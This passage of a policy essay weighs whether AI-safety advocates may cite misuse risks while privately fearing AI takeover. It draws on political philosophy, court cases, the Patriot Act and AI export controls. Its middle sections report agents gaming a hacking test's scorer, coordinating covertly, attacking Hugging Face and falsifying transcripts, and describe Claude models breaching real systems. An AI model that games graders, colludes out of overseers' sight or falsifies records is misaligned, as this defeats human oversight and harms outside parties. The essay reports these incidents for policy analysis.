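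Authorities elsewhere reported much the same. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). On December 5 the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

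These figures don't show how much of the rise AI caused. The Japanese count covers all unauthorized access, and investigators only suspect that AI played a part in many of the cases. The NCSC also said that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new capability. Its chief executive had said in early November that AI hadn't created new ways to attack but could find and exploit old flaws on an enormous scale, as reported in Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

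Still, three governments have reported attacks, which is much better evidence than anyone has for bioweapons. The reports support the claim that this kind of crime is frequent and costly. But none of them describes an attack near SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, so an advocate still has to rely on a forecast to argue that one could happen.

The strongest evidence for that forecast is a test result from December 1. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise AISI had built, although AISI hadn't planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC told organizations to reassess their risk.

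### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best account of how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, to investigate.

In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret code to prove it succeeded. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and noticed that they could leave messages for one another in the system that supplied their software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated this way, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

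Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents took less than four hours to work out how to generate the secret codes. They could have just submitted the codes, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts and reject a code they hadn't earned, so they spent days trying to fool it. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group.

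About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks they did so mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack was outside their assignment, and at least one agent called it malicious and refused to take part. Agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it checked.

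For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the investigators spent only six days on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many and too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact their report. METR said that, apart from cases noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. A commenter on a forum copy of the report thought these terms were far too restrictive and wanted access closer to what air-crash investigators get.

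The investigators had the message board itself, so the scale of the cooperation isn't in much doubt. Their account of the agents' motives is less certain because it relies on interpreting the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what caused the behavior.

The incident fits the usual definition of loss of control fairly well. The agents did real harm against their developer's wishes and continued for days. It is less clear that OpenAI couldn't have stopped them. The attack wound down after many of the runs ended on July 12, and METR's main findings don't include any agent resisting a shutdown. "Escaped supervision" might be more accurate than "uncontrollable", but a developer can't reliably stop hundreds of agents if it doesn't notice what they are doing.

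### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The company described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error gave them internet access. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

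A skeptic could reasonably call these industrial accidents, since Anthropic had told the models to attack something and given them false information about where they were. But Anthropic itself judged the behavior misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempts at concealment, whereas METR did find them at OpenAI. Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer. Martin reported in September that in most of the cases across the four companies, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing passwords or keys that someone had left exposed.

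By September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) was reporting that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. Members of Congress no longer treated the subject as science fiction. Bills followed the break-in, and Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI about a Senate subcommittee's plans to investigate the company's role in the attack, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

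### From a break-in to a takeover

Besides the break-in itself, people who fear an AI takeover can point out that hundreds of agents cooperated without permission, divided up the work and tried to falsify the records that people would use to check on them. A system trying to take power would need to do all of this, and in 2023 a skeptic could have called such behavior speculative.

But these agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI had assigned them to hack something. METR's main findings don't suggest that they were seeking money, computing power or lasting influence. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can accept the whole report and regard the episode as an elaborate case of cheating.

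The incidents don't establish whether such behavior would lead to disaster. Much more capable models might pursue equally narrow goals just as recklessly and resist anyone who got in their way, or developers might learn to supervise them, helped by embarrassments like this one. The incidents should probably make a reasonable person somewhat more worried about takeover, but nobody can derive a probability of extinction from them.

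The bioweapons argument has a similar gap, since none of the evidence above shows an attacker using AI to release a pathogen. Advocates who warn of a pandemic are extrapolating from planning exercises, much as those who warn of a takeover are extrapolating from break-ins. In both cases the recorded harm is far smaller than what people fear. So by late 2026 the adviser could no longer say she was offering the senator a proven danger in place of a speculative one. The senator might still find bioweapons easier to imagine, since people have made them before.

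### Which provisions the evidence supports

Misuse alone justifies testing models for hacking ability and knowledge of weapons before release. The tests are cheap compared with the models, and results change so quickly that a reassuring result from 2025 means little now. The British evidence about resold access also supports requiring companies to find out who is using their most capable models and to report serious attacks by users. Misuse alone also justifies protecting model weights from criminals.

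Critics can still argue that other measures would do more. A hospital that installs its security updates is harder to break into whichever model the attacker uses, and companies that sell DNA could screen their orders more carefully. ITIF favored rules like these, which apply to any technology. They are good policies, but they don't replace testing, because defenders need to know what the next model will be able to do.

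Evidence of misuse gives little support to rules about what happens inside an AI company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, with no malicious user involved, so a law that dealt only with customers wouldn't have applied. The risk of loss of control is needed to justify requiring companies to contain agents during tests, monitor them, and be able to shut them down. It is also needed to justify a duty to report an escape that injures nobody, which SB 53 may not require.

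But a legislator can support these provisions without accepting the most contested part of that rationale. Even if she thinks talk of extinction is nonsense, she can want companies to keep their agents out of other people's computers, and can support containment and monitoring for the same reason she supports rules about chemical leaks. After July 2026, an advocate for such rules could describe to her what had happened to Hugging Face, whereas in 2023 the advocate would have had to ask her to trust a forecast.

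Limits on automated AI research are different. The incidents show that agents can get out of control while working for a developer, which is a good reason to supervise them closely but not to slow down research the company can supervise. An advocate of a cap who doesn't rely on Ball and Kokotajlo's worry about concentrated power has to argue that people would lose the ability to supervise AI as it improved itself. That argument is much of the case for fearing takeover, so she can't justify the cap without raising takeover.

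## Whether unstated motives make a law less legitimate

Suppose an advocate persuades Congress to cap automated AI research by talking only about bioweapons. The law would be valid, because both houses passed it and the president signed it. But a company that had to obey it, or a voter who had supported it, might feel cheated. They would be questioning its *legitimacy*, meaning whether it has a fair claim to obedience from people who disagree with it. Most of us accept that we should generally obey laws we opposed if the vote was fair. Critics of misuse framing argue that a vote isn't quite fair when people behind the law hid why they wanted it.

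### The accountability argument

The democratic version of this complaint has four steps:

1. Voters and most legislators don't have time to study a bill, so they judge it largely by what its supporters say it is for.
2. Knowing the aim, they can debate whether it is worth the cost, check later whether the law achieved it, and vote out the politicians responsible if it didn't.
3. They can't do any of this with an aim that nobody has told them about.
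4. A law with a concealed aim therefore escapes some of the control that voters should have over it.

In *AI Risks*, published on Schneier on Security in 2023, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders made a related complaint about "coded language" in the AI debate. They warned that lawmakers who miss the subtext may also miss the consequences of the rules they are choosing. They suggested identifying the factions by their vocabulary. "Doomsayers" talk about extinction, "reformers" about bias and exploitation, and "warriors" about terrorists or China. This method would fail with the adviser in the opening example. A staffer who heard her describe terrorists with bioweapons would take her for a warrior and probably guess wrong about what she will ask for next year.

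Concealment also makes a law harder to evaluate. Suppose Congress requires companies to be able to shut down their models, and everyone says the reason is bioweapons. Over the next five years nobody releases an engineered virus, but AI agents escape from their test environments a dozen times and the companies are slow to stop them. The law's drafters might privately consider it a failure, but voters would probably think it had worked, so they wouldn't know to blame the drafters.

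The argument has weak points, though. Voters can judge a law by its text and effects as well as by its advertised aim. They can't vote out the adviser, who doesn't hold office, but they can vote out the senator, and if the senator supported the law because of bioweapons, the senator has told them the real reason. Concealment by a sponsor is therefore much worse than concealment by a sponsor's adviser. Whether State Senator Scott Wiener meant what he wrote about SB 1047 matters more than what his allies privately hoped the bill would do.

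The fourth step also applies mainly to provisions that fail the stand-alone test. If the threat of bioweapons alone justifies a law, voters have already debated a sufficient reason for it.

### Rawls and public reasons

People who make this argument often draw on the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he held that everyone must be able to know and openly acknowledge the basic principles of a just society. This *publicity condition* rules out principles that work only as long as most people don't know about them.

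Rawls was following Immanuel Kant, who had proposed that a plan affecting other people's rights is wrong if making it public would defeat it. We can apply this test to the adviser by imagining that she opens the meeting with, "I'm going to talk about bioweapons, because you'd stop listening if I told you what worries me most." If she is asking for tests of weapons knowledge, the staff might be annoyed but could still ask about the virology. If she is asking for a cap on AI research, the admission would probably defeat her proposal, because the bioweapons case for it was already weak.

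The test isn't perfect, because annoyed people sometimes reject good laws. Rawls was also writing about the principles that govern a whole society, so applying his condition to one meeting about one bill stretches it.

His later idea of *public reason* is closer to the dispute. Rawls thought that when people settle fundamental political questions, they should offer reasons that fellow citizens with different religions and philosophies could reasonably accept. A rule on incident reports probably isn't fundamental enough for this to apply, though a government power to halt research might be. The danger of bioweapons is a very good public reason, since people of almost every religion and philosophy oppose releasing a man-made plague.

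Whether AI takeover is a public reason is less obvious. It is a prediction, so people can accept it without adopting a new religion or philosophy. But Rawls wanted citizens to rely on scientific conclusions only when those weren't controversial, and in 2023 forecasts of takeover were very controversial. A strict follower of Rawls could have told the adviser to leave takeover out, which is nearly the opposite of what her critics want. That advice would have been weaker by late 2026, when she could cite the break-in at Hugging Face without relying on any forecast. Rawls also let people give other kinds of reasons as long as they eventually gave sufficient public ones, so he wouldn't have stopped her from mentioning takeover alongside bioweapons.

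### Whether public reasons must be sincere

In a 1997 essay Rawls added that people exercise political power properly only if they sincerely believe that the reasons they offer are sufficient. He didn't say that those had to be their only reasons, or their strongest. By this standard, an adviser who thinks bioweapons alone justify a testing law can honestly argue for it on that ground. She fails the standard if she then argues for the research cap on the same ground without believing that bioweapons alone justify it.

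Micah Schwartzman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has defended a duty of sincerity. His main argument is that public debate improves decisions by exposing people's reasons to criticism. If the adviser keeps her real reason to herself, the staff end up testing a different one. Her fear of takeover might rest on a mistake the staff could have spotted, or it might be sound, and they could have learned from it.

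But *Judicial Sincerity* (Schwartzman, 2008) also distinguishes sincerity from candor. Roughly, a sincere person says only what she believes, while a candid one also doesn't hold back things that matter. The adviser is sincere about bioweapons but not candid about takeover, which puts her somewhere in the middle of the scale from emphasis to deception. To call her talk illegitimate, a critic has to show that she also owed the staff candor, a much heavier duty that few people in Washington meet.

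Some philosophers think that even requiring sincerity is too strict. Carey proposed in *Public Reason-Honesty, Not Sincerity* that people should be honest about whether they believe the reasons they offer, but need not offer the reasons that persuade them. This rule would permit the adviser's talk. It would also permit a colleague who doubts the bioweapons danger to tell the staff, "I'm not convinced of this, but if you are, you should want this law." The colleague would break it only by pretending to share the staff's fear. Rawls had allowed something similar, which he called reasoning from conjecture, as long as the speaker was open about what she was doing. Schwartzman has defended the practice against the objection that it is insincere.

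In *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, Chrisman (2022) went further and argued that people worry too much about sincerity in politics. He cares more about what he calls discursive integrity, which means taking responsibility for claims by backing them up when someone disagrees or revising them if that fails. One of his examples is an official who justifies the use of force on grounds she doesn't believe but knows will convince people. He allows that this may be morally bad, but says the grounds might still be good and discussing them could lead people to a better decision.

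Chrisman also pointed out that people often don't know what they think about complicated questions. Someone may have only some of the habits that go with a belief, in which case there may be no fact about whether she is sincere. An adviser who can't tell whether she fears bioweapons or AI takeover more can't easily reveal her true motive when pressed, but she can still answer questions about virology and withdraw a claim that turns out to be wrong.

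He thinks legitimacy is at stake too. According to one influential theory, a minority has reason to accept a majority's decision only if people first exchanged reasons and took objections seriously. If that's right, an adviser who defends her bioweapons argument against hard questions does more to make a law legitimate than one who states her deepest fears but refuses to discuss them.

This is persuasive when the audience can check the argument. Chrisman says that on contested political matters we should look at people's reasons rather than just take their word. But a staffer with twenty minutes and no training in biology has to take the adviser's word for a lot, including how much a chatbot helps an amateur. The adviser's judgment of that could be skewed if she badly wants the law for another reason. Some advocates who cited the flawed 2023 bioweapons experiments may have been less careful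 because the conclusion suited them. So the staff have reason to want to know the adviser's motives even if she is willing to defend every claim she makes.

*Motive Matters*, a paper on liberalism and insincerity, describes a harder case, in which a man opposes affirmative action because he dislikes Black people. Without that dislike, he would oppose it less strongly or not at all. Reasonable people also oppose affirmative action, so he can borrow their arguments. Most of us would still think something was wrong with his part in the debate, but we would object mainly to the dislike itself, which he would be ashamed to admit. The adviser wants to prevent people from dying. A senator might find her fear silly, but he would have no reason to find it shameful.

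### An elite with private reasons

The British philosopher Bernard Williams would probably have been harder on her. He criticized Henry Sidgwick for what he called "Government House utilitarianism," after the residences of British colonial governors. Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher, thought it might be best for a few enlightened people to act on utilitarian principles while everyone else followed ordinary moral rules. The few might have to keep this secret. Williams objected that such people manage the public instead of reasoning with it, and can't explain what they are doing without undermining it. Chrisman notes that Williams later argued in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) that truthful officials help protect liberal democracies from tyranny.

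The adviser resembles Sidgwick's enlightened few if she has decided that senators can't handle the truth, and more so if many advisers have settled on the same message. The comparison is easy to make because effective altruism owes a good deal to utilitarianism. But Sidgwick's elite could impose its plans, while the adviser can only make a request, which a senator can refuse. People in her movement have also published their fears for years. Williams's objection applies better to officials who hold power and won't say why they are using it.

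In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that a modern legislature has no single intention. Its members have very different aims, and after enough amendments they may pass a text that matches nobody's original plan. They share only the words they voted on and a procedure that gave each of them an equal vote. Waldron thought a statute got its authority from that procedure, which lets people act together while they still disagree. If he is right, critics are wrong to look for the real motive behind SB 53, because there were dozens, and the adviser's was not among them.

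This seems right about the legislature, but even when a chamber has no single motive, concealment can do harm by changing whether a bill passes. Suppose a bill needs 41 votes in an 80-member chamber and passes with 45. If ten of those 45 members would have voted no had they known what its drafters feared, the bill would have failed with 35 votes. If only three would have voted no, it would still have passed with 42.

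A more useful question is whether a bill would have passed if everyone had known the motives behind it. Nobody can rerun a vote, but the legislative record sometimes helps answer this. SB 53 listed loss of control in its findings and definitions, so the text legislators passed mentioned that risk. The answer is less certain for SB 1047, even though a committee analysis mentioned extinction on its first page.

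### Why courts treat Congress and agencies differently

American courts mostly take Waldron's view of legislatures. In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest the Vietnam War. The year before, Congress had made it a crime to destroy a draft card. O'Brien argued that Congress had really wanted to silence protesters, and statements by a few members supported him. The government answered that the cards helped the draft run smoothly.

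The Supreme Court upheld O'Brien's conviction in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that one legislator's reason for giving a speech about a bill may not be the reason scores of others vote for it. He also thought it would be pointless to strike down an otherwise constitutional law, since Congress could pass the same text again after a "wiser" speech.

Under this rule, a company couldn't overturn a testing law by proving that its sponsor secretly feared superintelligence. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Court held that it can uphold ordinary economic regulation for a reason the legislature never had in mind. Judges do look into legislators' motives in a few areas, chiefly race and religion, but a fear of AI takeover isn't that kind of motive. In *Hunter v. Underwood* (1985), for example, the Court struck down a provision of Alabama's 1901 constitution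 that took the vote from people convicted of certain crimes, because its drafters had wanted to keep Black citizens from voting.

Judges are stricter with agencies. Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary in President Trump's first term, wanted the 2020 census to ask whether people were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But internal records showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court agreed that Ross had the legal power to add the question and could reasonably have decided to. It still rejected his decision because his explanation was "contrived," and the administration soon dropped the question.

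The Court said that an official may have unstated reasons in addition to the stated one. Ross's mistake was to give a reason that had little to do with his decision. If judges could review the adviser the same way, they would object only if her bioweapons argument were a pretext.

There are good reasons to treat Congress and agencies differently. The Constitution gives Congress its power to legislate and doesn't require it to explain itself, and voters can remove its members. An agency has only the power that Congress has delegated to it, and the Administrative Procedure Act lets judges set aside its decisions if it can't give a reasoned explanation. That requirement would be worthless if officials could make up their reasons. It is also easier to find out why an agency acted, since usually one person made the decision and left emails about it.

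The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Officials said they couldn't trust Anthropic not to tamper with its models. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened days before the designation to invoke a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security, and his department was still negotiating a contract with it right afterward. In August 2026 the judge found that officials had no "genuine fear" of sabotage and wanted to make an example of a critic. She ruled the designation arbitrary and also found violations of the First and Fifth Amendments. The government was likely to appeal,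 according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The difference between legislators and agency officials matters for AI laws because most of these laws leave important decisions to an agency. A legislator who is worried about AI takeover can cite bioweapons when voting for a shutdown power, and no court will object. But an official who later orders a shutdown has to give a reason he actually acted on.

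O'Brien's case shows that judges are badly placed to police legislators' motives, not that those motives are unimportant. Voters, unlike judges, can reject a senator because they dislike her reasons for supporting a valid law.

### Single-subject rules

Most state constitutions also have rules against hiding one law inside another. Georgia adopted an early one in response to a scandal. In 1795 the state's legislators, many of whom had taken bribes, sold an enormous area of western land to speculators through an act whose title referred to paying the state's troops. Georgia's 1798 constitution barred laws from containing anything that differed from their titles.

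California's constitution limits a statute to one subject, which its title must express, and Illinois has a single-subject rule for most bills. These rules make it harder to trade unrelated favors within a bill or add unexpected provisions, but they apply to the text, not to motives. California's courts usually accept a bill if its parts are reasonably connected to a common theme. SB 1047 would probably have survived a challenge, because its public computing cluster and its duties on developers both concerned advanced AI.

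A single-subject rule therefore barely addresses Dean Ball's complaint that large provisions got little debate, and it doesn't address the adviser at all. But in a state that enforces it, the rule would stop someone from attaching a cap on AI research to a highway bill. Someone could still try that in Congress, which has no such rule.

### Secret searches under the Patriot Act

Besides questioning whether a law had a proper start, critics fear that officials will use its powers for purposes nobody mentioned when asking for them. The Patriot Act, which President Bush signed six weeks after the September 11, 2001, attacks, is a good example.

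Section 213 of the act lets federal agents search a home or office secretly and tell the owner later, normally within 30 days. The agents need a warrant, and a judge has to find that immediate notice might do harm, such as prompting a suspect to flee. The Justice Department had told Congress that it needed this power against terrorism, according to ZNetwork's *Peekaboo I See You*. Courts have since had to report which crimes the warrants were for:

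| Fiscal year | Warrants | For drug crimes | For terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 7,627 requested | 5,982 (78%) | 28 (0.4%) |
| 2016 | 9,191 requested | 7,059 (77%) | 66 (0.7%) |
| 2020 | nearly 20,000 issued | more than 70% | fewer than 250 investigations |

The 2014 and 2016 figures come from two reports by the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, both titled *Applications for Delayed-Notice Search Warrants and Extensions*. The 2020 figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021). The pattern continued in fiscal 2023, when drug crimes accounted for 72% of the warrants, fraud for 6% and weapons offenses for 5%, according to the Administrative Office's *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*.

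Witmer-Rich's *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* reports that delayed-notice searches rose from about 25 in 2002 to 5,601 in 2012. It warns that the data include other kinds of search, so the totals may exaggerate how often agents secretly enter buildings. Hardly any of the warrants involved terrorism.

Section 213 covers evidence of any federal crime, as anyone who read it in 2001 could have seen, which is a reason to doubt that the police abused the law. Techdirt's *FBI's Use Of 'Sneak And Peek' Warrants Still Steadily Increasing* includes a warning that the power extended even to student loan cases. The Congressional Research Service describes two earlier cases in which agents secretly searched suspected methamphetamine labs. The federal appeals courts disagreed about what the law required for such searches. Section 213 settled that question, which mattered to drug investigators,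 while Congress was thinking about terrorists.

The law is legitimate by Waldron's standard, since Congress voted on the text and the police have used it as written. The accountability argument better explains what went wrong. In 2001 people debated secret searches of terrorists, but the police have also used them on drug suspects. People might have rejected that use, or accepted it with tighter limits.

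Congress partly repaired this when it reauthorized the act in 2005 and required the annual counts. It has kept the power since the counts began to appear. A defender can call that approval, though I suspect few voters have ever seen the counts.

The same could happen with an AI law. If a law promoted as protection against bioweapons lets an agency shut down models after any "serious incident," most of the shutdowns could involve fraud. Legislators could word the power narrowly and require the agency, from the start, to publish each year how many of its orders concerned weapons, hacking or loss of control.

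### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationalities, so it turned both models off for everyone.

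Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. According to Just Security, Commerce had often sent letters of this kind to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But unlike a buyer of chips, someone who uses a model over the internet never receives the model itself. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, because the existing rules hadn't traditionally covered it. The administration may therefore have used a power that Congress was still deciding whether to grant.

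The government didn't publish its reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. After Bloomberg published the letter, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* noted that Commerce had cited a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, including Russia and China. But the order applied to foreigners from every country, and the letter didn't say what military use the models had.

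The public had to learn the rest from interviews and posts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help make a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, and that other companies' models could find them too.

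This misuse argument may have been sincere. Even Anthropic accepted that someone had found a partial way around its safeguards. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 after a review. It might not have done so if it had only wanted to punish the company. But Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order and linked it to his own fight with Anthropic. Real worry and a grudge could both have played a part, and outsiders can't tell how much of each there was.

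Williams's complaint about rulers with private reasons fits this episode much better than the adviser. Officials used a confidential letter to withdraw a product from people around the world, and at first outsiders could not check why.

Something similar happened with the executive order on testing frontier models that President Trump signed the same month. The administration called the program voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that it amounted to involuntary licensing, and noted that OpenAI had also limited a model's release at the government's request. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion, and reported that officials had finished the framework in August without publishing it. Withholding the licensing rules prevents voters from debating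 them, whatever anyone's motives were.

Opponents of AI regulation can fairly cite the June order as a warning. If officials can stretch an export law this far, they might also stretch one about catastrophic risk. But the officials had no catastrophic risk law and improvised with a power meant for something else. A narrower statute might have restrained them. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process for such decisions. Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process "grounded in technical facts."

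### Judging the law and judging the advocate

A law can be legitimate even if its advocates were dishonest, though people in this dispute often treat legitimacy and honesty as one question. Suppose a staffer asks the adviser whether AI takeover worries her, and she lies and says it doesn't. He then has a good reason not to trust her again. But if legislators held hearings on her testing law, read its text and passed it, and the risk of bioweapons justifies it, a company can't reasonably refuse to run the tests because she lied to the staffer.

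A law's legitimacy can also be weak when its advocates are open about their motives. An advocate might tell everyone she meets that she wants to cap AI research because she fears extinction, and a friendly senator might then add the cap to a thousand-page spending bill the night before the vote. She has been honest, but the people bound by the law never had a chance to argue about it.

An advocate's dishonesty damages a law mainly when it changes the result, or when the reason legislators heard doesn't justify what they passed. The damage is greater when the dishonest person is a sponsor, because other members rely on a sponsor's word. The adviser's silence about her motive probably does little damage to a testing law, but it does a lot if she wins a research cap by talking only about bioweapons.

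Legislators can repair that damage by debating the law again once they know the reasons, and a fixed expiry date would force them to. Congress set expiry dates for many of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers but made Section 213 permanent, so that section never had to come up for renewal. If Congress renewed a cap on AI research after the adviser's fears became public, companies could no longer complain that nobody had debated the real reason. Renewal might not restore the trust of the staffer she lied to.

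## Whether a gap between reasons and motives costs trust or votes

The adviser in the opening example leaves out AI takeover because she expects the senator's staff to stop listening if she mentions it. Her critics think the staff would hear her out, and will trust her less if they later discover what she left out. Evidence could settle both predictions. There is now a fair amount of evidence on how politicians react to open talk of extinction, but very little on how they react to learning that someone avoided the subject.

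### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Governor Newsom didn't mention extinction or accuse the bill's supporters of hiding anything. He agreed with State Senator Scott Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

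People who think the bill was too alarming can cite that last demand. Earlier that month, Newsom had told a technology conference that some AI risks were demonstrable and others hypothetical, and that he couldn't solve for everything. If bioweapons already sounded hypothetical to him, talk of takeover would probably have made things worse. Nate Soares, who thought the bill was too mild to be believed, can cite the complaint about basic functions, since Newsom seemed to treat the bill as ordinary product regulation aimed at the wrong products. Newsom could also have written the same message if he mainly wanted to keep technology companies happy.

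The misuse framing may have hurt the bill by making Newsom's main objection harder to answer. If the danger is a terrorist with a chatbot, it's natural to ask why a small model trained on virology data should be exempt. Covering only the largest models is easier to explain to someone who fears losing control of AI, because a system that could outwit its developer would probably be among the most capable. Supporters who talked only about weapons and cyberattacks gave up that argument, though they could still say that dangerous new abilities tend to appear first in the largest models. There's also no sign that Newsom would have found the takeover argument more persuasive.

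A single veto can't decide between the two readings, because each is a claim about how a different bill would have fared, one blunter and the other tamer, and Newsom received neither. The closest thing to a second test came a year later, when he signed SB 53 even though its findings named loss of control. That is evidence against the view that the phrase alone is enough to stop a bill. But SB 53 also imposed much lighter duties and drew on the work of a group Newsom had convened, and AI had advanced for another year. Any of these could explain why he signed it.

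Congress hasn't provided a clearer test. By early December 2026, no law had come from either the "kill switch" bill, with its open references to rogue models, or the Senate negotiations that Ted Cruz described in terms of weapons.

### Lobbying openly about extinction

The best evidence about candor comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence and tells lawmakers directly that AI could cause human extinction. Its U.S. director is Connor Leahy, who in 2023 accused his colleagues of lying, so the organization is in effect testing his advice to be candid.

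In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes meetings she held for ControlAI between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. She held eight meetings with staff alone and briefed over 70 UK parliamentarians. Slightly more than a third sat in the House of Commons, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. One in three of those she met agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly.

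In a follow-up, *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, she recalls that when she first showed the campaign's statement to politicians and staffers, several told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction." The adviser believes almost exactly the same thing about the senator's staff. But by February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed the statement.

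The fullest evaluation of the campaign is a forum post co-written by lgonza (2026). According to the post, the campaign had 125 signatories by May 5, 2026, of whom 93 sat in the UK Parliament and 32 in the other legislatures. About three full-time staff did the work. Among lawmakers who hadn't supported the cause before a meeting, about 48.5% signed afterward.

That is much better than one in three, and it isn't clear why. The pitch may have improved, AI was more in the news, and García Martínez regularly asked lawmakers to introduce her to colleagues, who may have been easier to persuade. Even if the higher rate applied to all 160 or so meetings, it would account for only about 78 signatures, so more than 40 people probably signed in some other way. Some signed by email, and the evaluation attributes five to ten supporters to messages from constituents.

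The evaluators weren't independent of ControlAI. They belong to the Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff founded. Much of their data came from ControlAI, which also had the chance to comment on a draft. They disclosed all of this and invited criticism. They also concluded that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, but a count of signatures is weak evidence for that.

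To judge whether 125 was impressive, they compared it with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, had signed up 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 members of Parliament in about 12 months. ControlAI gained supporters at a rate of about 94 a year, for a cause that hardly any politician had heard of.

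This suggests that ControlAI recruits quickly, but it is little help with the adviser's choice, because the other campaigns had different causes and asked for different things. She needs to compare ControlAI's results with those from a similar group of lawmakers who heard only about bioweapons and were then asked to support the same regulation, but there was no such group. A team with that message might have persuaded two-thirds of such lawmakers, or one in ten. The lawmakers who agreed to a meeting may also have been unusually open to the subject, since ControlAI's signatories are only about 9% of the parliamentarians it could have approached.

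The statement is also milder than the briefings. It opens by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company leaders have called the risk of extinction a global priority. Beyond that, it says only that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should bring in the binding regulation it had promised. Even the most candid campaign in this field has therefore left its supporters some room to disagree about the reasons. A politician could sign the statement while privately doubting that AI will kill anyone, or while thinking of a hostile government with a superintelligent weapon.

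The adviser could easily copy García Martínez's method. She shows the lawmaker the 2023 extinction statement and lets him read the list of signatories, so that she doesn't have to prove on her own authority that AI could cause extinction. She also warns that lawmakers will eventually notice if a lobbyist changes her message to suit the audience, and will stop trusting her. That is plausible, particularly in a legislature where people discuss what lobbyists tell them, but it is based on one lobbyist's judgment rather than on measurement.

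### From signatures to laws

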